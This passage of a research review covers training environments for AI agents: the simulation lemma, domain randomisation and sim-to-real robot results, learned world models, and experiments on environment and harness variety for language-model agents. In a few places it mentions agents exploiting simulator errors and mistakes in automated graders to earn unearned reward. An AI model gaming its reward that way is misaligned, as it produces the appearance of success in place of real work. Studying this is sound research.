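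An unlimited supply of correct tasks could still be useless. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems. In their view, steering such a system without making it less open-ended is an unsolved problem.

### Whether growth has ever been unbounded

None of these systems has shown unbounded growth in ability. The original POET and AdA levelled off. Enhanced POET was still producing new challenges when its runs ended, and AlphaGo kept surprising experts, but one was limited to a walker on an obstacle course and the other to Go.

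It is harder to say how much of the growth came from computing power. Replay improved results in Procgen without extra levels or training steps, so the choice of tasks has a separate effect. But AdA also benefited from a larger network. In Kinetix, a plateau that might have seemed to come from a shortage of useful levels disappeared when researchers ran many more copies of the game. When an agent stops improving, researchers therefore can't tell whether the environment or the learner is the limit until they change one of them.

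The POET experiments come closest to such a test. Enhanced POET changed several things at once, but the researchers also tried its new novelty measure and new swap rule separately, each with the old way of describing courses. Both versions produced courses about as varied and difficult as the original's. This suggests that the richer landscapes were what kept the system going past 20,000 rounds, although using them still took a great deal of computing power.

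Wang and colleagues suggest that POET's algorithm may have no limit of its own and that only the world of obstacle courses is finite. Nobody can test this without an environment that never runs out of new tasks. Hughes and colleagues propose the internet as a much richer environment, since people keep adding to it.

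## Experiments on simulator accuracy

POET's walkers only had to cross simulated ground, so the simulator didn't have to match real terrain. A real robot trained in a simulator has to work in the real world afterwards, but its policy fits the simulator's rules, including the mistaken ones. If the floors in the delivery robot's simulated office have slightly too much grip, the robot will learn to take corners too fast for real floors and will skid on them.

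Training also tends to produce agents that exploit simulator errors that increase their reward. If the simulator lets the robot pass through the edge of a door frame, this shortcut saves a second on every delivery, and the learning algorithm will reinforce it like any other good move.

### How small errors add up

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the *simulation lemma*, which limits the difference between the reward a policy earns in a simulator and the reward it earns in reality. The lemma assumes that later rewards count for less, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead, which is called its effective horizon. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) is

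|V_sim(π) − V_real(π)| ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)²

where V is the total discounted reward of policy π and ε is the simulator's average error. At each step, the error is the largest difference between an event's simulated probability and its real one. The average covers the situations that the policy meets in the simulator.

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it is upright. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it has a 0.1% chance of falling and never getting up at each step, so ε is 0.001.

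| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Reward in the simulator | Largest loss the lemma allows | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 500 |

When the horizon grows tenfold, the limit on lost reward grows about a hundredfold, because the robot has ten times as many chances to fall and loses ten times as much reward when it does. At 1,000 steps the limit is about twice the total reward, so it guarantees nothing. The robot actually loses half its reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a stricter limit that no further analysis can improve. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers that progress has to come from better ways of training simulators.

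*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward do less damage than errors in the physics. A wrong score at one step doesn't put the robot in the wrong place for the next. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for deterministic environments, but the result holds only if small differences don't grow faster than discounting shrinks them. That condition is likely to fail when a fraction of a millimetre determines whether a peg slides into a hole or catches on the rim.

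Under the lemma, errors matter only in the states the policy visits. A simulator that models stairs badly is good enough for a robot that never uses them. But training changes where the robot goes, so a simulator that seemed accurate when engineers tested it may be much less accurate for the final policy.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can train a policy to work in many imperfect simulators instead of trying to perfect one. *Domain randomisation* changes the simulator's settings at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variant. For the delivery robot, these settings might include floor grip, parcel weight, camera angle and wall colour.

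Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the method to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter. This was supervised learning, but other researchers soon used the same idea in reinforcement learning and randomized physical properties such as friction.

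According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first and then randomise around the result, so that the range of variants is likely to include real conditions. Training then favours the policy with the best average reward over all the variants. The policy often has a memory. If the delivery robot remembers the last few seconds, for example, it can notice its wheels slipping and slow down. Without a memory, it would have to drive slowly on every floor.

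Someone still has to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may leave out the real world, and ranges that are too wide may prevent an untrained agent from ever succeeding. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated the choice with automatic domain randomisation, which generates increasingly difficult variants as training goes on, much as POET did with obstacle courses. Networks trained only in simulation could solve a Rubik's Cube with a real five-fingered robot hand. Those with a memory showed signs of adapting to the real hand while using it.

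### From simulation to hardware

Several research groups have published success rates for the same policies in simulation and on real robots. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over from a surgeon who is holding a wound open with a retractor. *Zero-HLM* (2026) is about humanoids that walk up to objects and handle them. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) uses a flexible arm moved by tendons. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares ordinary and automatic randomisation with a new method in which a large pretrained model guides the randomisation.

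| Robot and task | Source | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical robot, grasping a retractor | *SimRetract* | 94% | 90% |
| The same, without an instrument mask | *SimRetract* | 88% | 22% |
| Pick and place, ordinary randomisation | *DexSim2Real* | 93% | 72% |
| Pick and place, automatic randomisation | *DexSim2Real* | 94% | 78% |
| Pick and place, new method | *DexSim2Real* | 97% | 92% |
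| Humanoid, one handling task | *Zero-HLM* | 39% | 35% |
| Flexible arm, grasping | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | 73% | 76% |
| Flexible arm, operating a switch | *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | 73% | 78% |

The flexible arm's better results on hardware probably mean little, because they come from only 21 and 23 attempts. The surgical robot and the humanoid learned by imitating simulated demonstrations, not from reward, but they are no less dependent on the simulator.

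A simulator that is accurate enough for one policy can be useless for another. The surgical researchers tried eight versions of their system, whose success rates ranged from 80% to 96% in simulation but from 22% to 90% on the robot. For example, removing a step that smooths the robot's movements lowered success by 8 percentage points in simulation and 36 on the robot. A version chosen for its simulated score could easily have performed badly on the robot.

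In other cases, simulated and real scores agree fairly well. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots without any special training. In both simulation and reality, its success rate fell as the tasks got harder and reached zero at the hardest level. With only three trials per task, the benchmark could have missed sizeable differences between the two.

Success rates above 90% also depend on the task. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five kinds of policy only on simulated data, then tested them on a real robot arm. The best averaged 25% success over four tasks, with 40% at putting a banana on a plate and 10% at hanging a mug on a rack. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation, so the low success rates are probably due mainly to the difficulty of the tasks, not to the simulator.

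Real training data doesn't always work much better than simulated data. In *Zero-HLM*, a policy based on real demonstrations succeeded in 40% of real attempts, compared with 35% for one based on simulated demonstrations. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) also reports 35% success on a real robot, after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. Policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations did worse, but they used a different kind of network, so the comparison is loose.

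### Appearance and physics

The mask in *SimRetract* marks the instrument in the camera image. Without it, the policy had to cope with all the visual differences between the simulated operating room and the real one. *FetchMan* (2026) found a similar problem with a humanoid that trained only in simulation and fetched objects in 73% of real attempts. When the researchers replaced its vision network, DINOv3, with SigLIP, success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%, and the real robot never fetched anything. They think DINOv3 is better at recognising shapes, which look much the same in simulation and reality.

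Simulators don't have to look real. Both groups succeeded by changing what the policy got from the images, without making the images more realistic, and Tobin and colleagues deliberately used unrealistic textures. Appearance matters much less if the policy learns from enough variety or the system filters out irrelevant visual detail. Liu and colleagues' comparison of Sokoban with ALFWorld suggests that realism is also a poor guide for language-model agents.

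An experiment in *Zero-HLM* separated appearance from movement more directly. The researchers replayed simulated movements on the real robot, then replaced the simulated images in the training data with real camera images while keeping the simulated actions. They concluded that the actions carried over to reality and that the mismatch between simulated and real images was an important limit.

Physics is harder to filter out, since a wheel slips whether or not the policy can see why. But the physics doesn't always have to be exact either. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained a policy on a rough model of soil. The policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, both on a real excavator and in a second simulator with more accurate soil. Without the main randomisation, its success rate was below 20% in both. Training on many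 kinds of soil apparently mattered more than modelling the soil accurately.

### Contact, friction and soft materials

Robots are harder to simulate when they handle objects. The forces between two hard objects appear suddenly when they touch, and a tiny error in position can change what happens next. Friction depends on materials, wear and dirt, none of which a designer can reliably judge from a photograph. Cloth, rope and soil can take so many shapes that simulators have to simplify them.

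Simulators are becoming more accurate. In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) reports that researchers are moving from walking robots to ones that align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software, so the account is unlikely to cover failures in much detail. The flexible arm's designers approximated a continuously bending robot in a simulator made for rigid bodies, which shows that a simplification can be good enough.

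Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that building a simulation with the properties that determine success is labour-intensive. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Worlds2Real*, gave much of this work to an AI agent. The agent reconstructs a scene from photographs or video and chooses a suitable physical model for each object, such as particles for cloth and flexible rods for rope. It then guesses the physical quantities, for example by estimating an object's mass from its volume and an assumed density. If a recording of a real interaction is available, the agent runs simulations with different values of friction, damping and stiffness and compares the resulting movements with the recorded ones.

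The agent also makes varied copies of each scene. When Gu and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, policies trained in more varied scenes performed better in new ones.

Another option is to leave the details of contact out of what the policy learns. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy learns in simulation where to touch an object and how the object should move. A separate controller, with a few mass and stiffness settings adjusted for the real robot, computes the robot's movements. The combined system pushed most objects correctly every time and succeeded in 88% of attempts at a harder repositioning task. A policy that learned everything in simulation succeeded in 35% of real attempts, and the controller alone succeeded in none.

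### Simulators learned from recordings

A neural network can learn from video what usually happens next, without engineers writing the rules. AI companies call such networks world models, although here the network serves as the agent's environment and not just as its internal prediction. In a post about its Genie 2 model, Google DeepMind (2024) said one reason to build them was that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had traditionally held back general agents that act in 3D worlds. Ngo had predicted a similar bottleneck in 2020.

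*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns text into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. The model generates each frame from the text, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It stores no map, so a building that goes out of view stays the same only if the model still has the relevant frames in memory. The worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, but the model's visual memory goes back only about one minute, and small inaccuracies tend to accumulate.

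Google opened its successor, Genie 4, to some subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 adds sound and live editing, but continuous interaction is still limited to a few minutes, and objects and visual details can drift (Google DeepMind, *Genie 4*). *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a visitor to a castle who turns a corner and comes back to find an extra tower. A delivery robot training in a simulator could not learn to remember which corridors it had searched if the corridors kept changing.

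Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, aimed to simulate the rules of a single game accurately. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. A person then tried 16 tasks inside the simulation, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. Only 5 could be completed in the best earlier model, because after the player placed a few blocks, it tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's memory lasts just 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

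Hafner and colleagues could not run the same test on Genie 3, which offered only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Genie 3's worlds can look like photographs, but the blocky Minecraft simulation is more faithful for an agent that has to learn to build a wall, because it gets the results of placing a block right.

### Agents trained in learned simulators

Dreamer 4's agent first imitated recorded players, then practised by reinforcement learning only inside the learned simulation, never in the game. Each practice run started from a real recorded moment and had a limited length, and a separate part of the network estimated later reward. Limiting the length of the runs gave errors less time to build up, which matters because the simulation lemma's error bound grows with the square of the horizon.

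The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the real game, with a list of intermediate goals to guide it. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of sessions, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond, the last goal, in 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. An agent that started from a general model of images and text and learned only by imitating players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of sessions. Practice in simulation helped most with the later goals.

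In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tried training an agent in more varied worlds. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is based on Google's Gemini, sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. After it had learned to play commercial video games, the team had it practise in city scenes that Genie 3 generated. A Gemini model scored its attempts from 0 to 100. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes where the agent had not practised.

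Most of the tasks involved finding the way to a target, such as a red mushroom, and the team calls the result preliminary. The grader is also a weak point because the team adjusted its scoring to match human preferences on only a small set of recordings, so part of the gain could come from attempts that Gemini wrongly scores as successful. Robotics researchers have the same problem. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses an image classifier to determine from the generated frames whether the robot has finished, so a policy could exploit mistakes in either the simulated world or the classifier.

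SIMA 2 also provides some evidence about what models don't learn from pretraining. Two Gemini models of the time, without any training on games, completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks. They had learned a great deal from text and images, but not how to control a character well.

Learned simulators have so far produced modest gains for real robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven of them. When tested in a conventional simulator, all of the policies did better than before this training, but worse than policies trained in that conventional simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the learned simulators completed 25% and 30% of the stages, compared with 10% without this training.

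Learned simulators may already be more useful for comparing policies than for training them. In all four tasks in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies that did better in the simulator also tended to do better on the real robot. The simulated scores were slightly too high, but this matters little when only comparing policies.

Language models can simulate software in a similar way, by predicting in words how a program or website will respond. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) reports that agents trained in thousands of these simulated environments improved more than agents trained only in real ones. The simulator was trained on over 10 million records of interaction with real environments.

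### How much has to come from the real world

Some researchers doubt that any simulator can replace reality. Brooks called the world its own best model, and Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that an agent will keep meeting things it hasn't learned. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists everyday examples: objects move, clutter builds up, the light changes, and the same action turns out slightly differently each time. World Labs, which had just acquired a simulator company, nevertheless concludes that simulation is the way to prepare for such variation.

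In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot training to follow the same path as language models, starting with large-scale imitation and then moving to reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder favours conventional physics simulators built from real scenes over learned simulators.

The surgical robot and the excavator both succeeded about 90% of the time without real practice, which refutes the strongest form of the doubt. But each does one job, and engineers knew in advance which variations to include in the simulation. The much lower scores in *AffordSim* suggest that simulation is not yet enough for robots that must handle many household objects. Combining simulation with real practice may work better for them. In *TwinBridge* (2026), a laboratory robot first learns in a digital copy of its workplace and then continues learning on the real equipment,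 where a human operator can take over.

Learned simulators still depend on the real environment, because their knowledge comes from recordings of it. Hafner and colleagues trained a simulator on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but included the player's controls for only 100 of those hours. Its response to actions was at least 85% as accurate as when they included the controls for every hour. In another test, they supplied controls only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and plain video for two other regions with different scenery. Accuracy in those regions was still more than three quarters of what it was with the full data. When they left out the video of those regions as well, the model simulated one of them, the Nether, poorly.

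A learned simulator can therefore apply what it has learned about actions to a place for which it has no action data, as long as its training data shows that place. That would make practice much cheaper, since ordinary video is easier to get than robot time. Video is probably less useful for learning about weight, grip and stiffness, which often become apparent only when someone pushes or lifts an object.

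## Experiments on training environments for language-model agents

A language model learning to use software can practise in the software itself or in a program that works the same way, so it rarely faces the mismatch between simulation and reality that robots do. Its developers still have to decide which programs, and how many, to use for training. Researchers have studied this choice by training copies of one model in different environments and comparing the results. Nearly all of the models in these experiments have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

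### Why a model must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail

Most of the experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16, and a grader scores each attempt. GRPO then compares each score with the average for the group. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s

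where R_i is its score, R̄ is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times and gets 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If it succeeds four times, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If it instead succeeds once in 64 attempts, the success has an advantage of 7.9 and each failure −0.13, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if the attempts all fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model has used computing power without learning anything.

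A model with a 2% success rate will fail 64 times in a row with probability 0.98^64, or about 27%. So 64 attempts include a success about 73% of the time, while eight attempts include one only 15% of the time. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is:

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
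| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but the number needed grows quickly as the rate falls. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group would need about 1,300 attempts to have the same 73% chance. The most useful tasks are those the model completes about half the time. Rutherford and colleagues' score for choosing levels, p(1 − p), is also highest there, because it is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1.

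Developers therefore discard many tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, began one stage with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 generated environments. Its developers kept only tasks they had evidence were solvable, then removed those the model solved reliably or never solved, which left about 2,000. A stronger model would have needed a different selection, so the size of a collection is a poor guide to how much a particular model can learn from it.

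In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,036 easy, medium or hard programming problems. Easy problems brought quick gains, mostly on other easy problems. The model learned slowly from hard problems because it rarely earned a reward. Medium problems gave the best balance, with better results than easy ones on medium and hard tests.

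The researchers also made easier versions of hard problems to serve as stepping stones. Models trained on the resulting chains of problems solved more of the medium and hard training problems than models trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty, but did only marginally better on separate tests. Stepping stones mattered much more for POET's walkers, perhaps because the walkers started with no skills.

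Developers can also give partial credit. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into conditions that a program can check. The reward is the share of conditions the model meets, so two failed attempts can get different scores. Another approach is to keep redesigning the environment as the model improves. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model does this in a small grid world. Environments designed by a model with 4 billion parameters were better for training than hand-made curricula or environments designed by much larger commercial models.

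### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the online shop WebShop, the box puzzle Sokoban, the household ALFWorld or the laboratory SciWorld, and tested it in the other three. The model first imitated recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. These are its success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
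| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly in every environment it trained in, but all twelve of its scores in other environments fell. The best training environments only made these drops smaller. When the researchers started with a model that had not been trained to imitate the recordings, two of six scores in other environments rose, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

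Agents lost an average of 2.2 points in other environments after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute this order to the length of the descriptions and the number of steps per attempt, the two properties they measured. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both, while WebShop has few steps and ALFWorld has short descriptions.

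Four environments are too few to establish this pattern. Many other properties could put them in roughly the same order, and even these two properties don't fit perfectly, since Sokoban is higher than SciWorld on both but came second. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

ALFWorld is much more realistic than Sokoban, but the model trained on Sokoban scored about 3 points higher than the model trained on ALFWorld in both WebShop and SciWorld. These two environments provide a fair test because neither model had reinforcement learning in them. However, ALFWorld training raised the model's score in ALFWorld by much more than Sokoban training raised the score in Sokoban, so ALFWorld training may have changed the model more.

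To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban model for twice as long, until its own gain was larger than the ALFWorld model's. It then scored 36.9% in WebShop, still well ahead of the ALFWorld model, but only 9.7% in SciWorld, where its lead disappeared and the two models scored about the same. These results show that realism doesn't guarantee better transfer, but not that abstract puzzles are generally better.

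Other evidence also suggests that realism is often unnecessary. Luo (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained models to answer questions by searching articles about fictional worlds, which a simple program had written from templates. The models learned no true facts, but they got better at searching for real information, and on newer tests they often did better than models trained on real data. The number of facts a model had to connect to answer a question mattered more than other kinds of complexity. This fits the idea that long tasks help, at least when each step depends on the one before.

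### Adding irrelevant text

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the rules, tasks and rewards the same but changed the descriptions in half of the training attempts by adding text unrelated to the goal. An agent that had to slice an apple might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. Domain randomisation does much the same for robots when it varies the colour of the walls.

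The extra text raised the combined score in the other three environments by 7.0% after ALFWorld training, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban. These are relative gains, equal to averages of 1.2, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Only one of the nine scores exceeded the starting model's, so the extra text mostly reduced the losses.

This is better evidence than the ranking of four environments, because the researchers changed only one thing. But the added text contained nothing useful, so it probably helped by making the model practise finding the relevant details rather than by giving it more to learn about the world. Too much added text made the tasks too hard to learn. The researchers did not vary planning length in the same way, so the ranking is still the only evidence that it matters.

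Other choices made a larger difference than the extra text. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before acting, the model trained in ALFWorld still did well there, but its success rate in WebShop was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. It had apparently learned habits that were useful only in the simulated household.

Imitating recorded attempts beforehand also protected some abilities. Sokoban training cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model that had not imitated the recordings, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the one that had. The recordings did not include Sokoban, and imitation had the opposite effect on that ability. After WebShop training, the model without imitation kept its Sokoban score, while the other lost about a third of its own. What a model learned from earlier can therefore matter as much as its current training environment.

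### When practice in one environment helps in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got more encouraging results from a similar experiment. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments: SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about making Minecraft items; and BabyAI, a grid world. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment.

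The gains in other environments were small, though. Training raised the smaller model's score by an average of 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3.3 points elsewhere. The larger model gained 41 and 3.4 points. Skills carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on easier WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on harder ones from 17 to 78.

SearchQA training raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, plausibly because the model had learned to use a search engine. Before training, it tended to paste its whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Afterward, it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results.

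Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, reducing the larger model's WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, so Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. But the smaller model had the same list in BabyAI and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

Xi and colleagues also found that training on ALFWorld improved average scores in other environments, while Liu and colleagues found that it lowered them. The starting models may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues started with models already trained on some of the test environments, so those models had specific skills to lose. Xi and colleagues started with general-purpose models, which could gain from any practice at acting step by step. This explanation is uncertain because the two groups also used different model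 families and allowed different numbers of steps.

Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. A model that trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft kept its WebShop score and did slightly better in TextCraft than a model that had trained only in TextCraft. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them.

### Adding environments on a fixed budget

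When the total amount of training is fixed, each additional environment leaves less practice in the others. Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether adding environments is still worthwhile for programming. One model trained on 20,000 problems in a single environment, where it had to write a function that fits some examples. Another trained on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 in each of three more environments, where it had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes a test fail.

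The model trained in four environments did better on mathematics tests, although neither model had trained on mathematics. On programming tests, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. By contrast, increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little benefit. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the particular environments the researchers added, since predicting a program's output often involves careful calculation.

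*RLVE* (2025) reports similar results on a larger scale, using 400 environments that generate problems and make them harder as the model improves. Training in more of these environments consistently improved the model's performance in environments it had not trained in.

In *EnvScaler*, language models wrote 191 environments, each a program with a database and, on average, about 19 tools. Each environment cost about a dollar to generate. When Song and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples from increasing numbers of environments, its scores kept rising, but the first 20 environments brought the largest improvement. In this experiment the model was imitating a stronger model, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

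Song and colleagues also trained models on two halves of their environments, the half most similar to those in one of the tests and the half least similar. Both worked about equally well. The models probably learned general habits of using tools, such as checking a record before changing it, which don't depend much on the subject.

### When more environments make a model worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 image-based environments, including mazes, card games and logic puzzles. They kept 30 for testing and trained models on different numbers of the others. With a fixed training budget, performance rose and fell unpredictably as they added environments.

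One possible reason was that the model had less practice in each environment. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the number of training samples fixed at 256 per environment. Success in unfamiliar environments still peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the model trained on 160 had more practice in total.

Zhu and colleagues made two versions of six environments, one with pictures and one with the same information as text. They compared a single model trained on all six with six specialized models that each trained on one. The single model's average score was 1.3% lower than the specialized models' with text and 10.7% lower with images, so images were part of the reason it fell behind. Each model had the same total amount of practice, so the single model nearly matched the others on text with only about a sixth as much practice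 in each environment.

The researchers found that some environments duplicated each other. Practising rotating a grid of numbers raised the model's success at reading one in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than practising the spiral task itself did. Other environments interfered with each other. Training in some pairs of image environments pushed the network's weights in strongly opposed directions.

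Zhu and colleagues used these findings to choose 30 training environments. They had a language model analyse recorded attempts and list the abilities that each environment required. Then they added environments one at a time, each time picking the one with the best value of

new abilities − overlap − conflict

where overlap is its similarity to environments already chosen, and conflict is how strongly it pushes the weights in an opposing direction. These are the scores in unfamiliar environments, on a scale of 0 to 100, where single-step tasks need one answer and multi-step tasks a series of actions:

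| Training environments | 4B model, single-step | 4B model, multi-step | 8B model, single-step | 8B model, multi-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| 30 from a range of categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Models trained on the 30 chosen environments scored higher in every column than models trained on all 170. When the smaller model trained on the full set with 5.7 times as much data, it scored 20.5 on single-step tasks and 9.8 on multi-step ones. Training on the chosen set still gave better results, but by only half a point on single-step tasks. Selecting environments therefore saved a great deal of computation, and on multi-step tasks the extra computation didn't make up for the lack of selection.

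The term for avoiding conflict was essential to the method. Without it, the smaller model's multi-step score fell from 12.2 to 6.8, which is worse than with no training. Choosing environments with very different written descriptions also worked poorly. Two puzzles can look unrelated and still require the same ability, so people who judge a collection by its themes may overestimate its variety.

Selecting environments also seems to help agents that type commands into a computer terminal. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a method that uses fewer than 30% of the environments in a collection called TMax, yet consistently improves generalisation. Its developers argue that a model needs to learn both individual skills and ways of working that it can reuse across tasks. For example, a collection could cover every command but give no practice at checking whether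 a repair worked.

### Varying the software around the model

A language-model agent works through software called a *harness*, which gives it instructions, runs its commands and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. An agent may adapt to one harness and do badly with another, even on the same tasks.

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: instructions, tools, observations, memory and working procedure. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, gives them meaningless names and adds fake ones that do nothing. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, many of these changes create a new environment, because the same command gets a different response.

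The researchers chose 18 of the 243 harnesses for training. Any two versions of different parts, such as the meaningless tool names and a particular set of instructions, appeared together in exactly two of the 18. They then tested the models with other combinations and with Claude Code, a commercial harness that was not used in training. Success rates on their main set of office and file-handling tasks were:

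| Model and training | New combinations | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, untrained | 18.1% | 33.9% |
| 4B, one harness | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| 4B, 18 harnesses | 52.8% | 45.4% |
| 30B, untrained | 34.8% | 37.6% |
| 30B, one harness | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 30B, 18 harnesses | 58.6% | 49.6% |

When trained with one harness, the larger model succeeded 59.8% of the time with that harness but only 48.1% with new combinations. When trained with 18, it scored 59.6% and 58.6%. Training with more harnesses almost eliminated the model's dependence on a familiar one, with almost no loss in performance.

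On the same training budget, the smaller model did worse when trained with all 243 harnesses than with the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included those in the test. Over 300 training steps of 16 tasks, each of the 243 harnesses came up about 20 times on average, compared with about 270 times for each of the 18. The model also did worse with 18 harnesses picked at random than with the balanced set, succeeding on 47.9% of new combinations.

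### Why the results differ

The studies with favourable results mostly added environments that require related skills. Sancaktar and colleagues' four environments all involve understanding short programs, and the 18 harnesses all present the same kind of office task. The fitted curves from He and colleagues, which showed environments helping more than tasks or attempts, came from mathematics and coding. Zhu and colleagues' environments range from poker to counting trees in a graph, so training in one is less likely to help in another.

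Difficulty also explains part of the difference. *RLVE* adjusts its problems to the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues' smaller model often couldn't read the images well enough to succeed, and under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of 16 attempts that all fail. Text descriptions of the images roughly doubled the untrained model's success on single-step tasks. Providing such help at first and gradually withdrawing it raised the multi-step score in unfamiliar environments from 12.2 to 16.8. Adjusting difficulty by *RLVE*'s method, without this help, raised it to 13.7.

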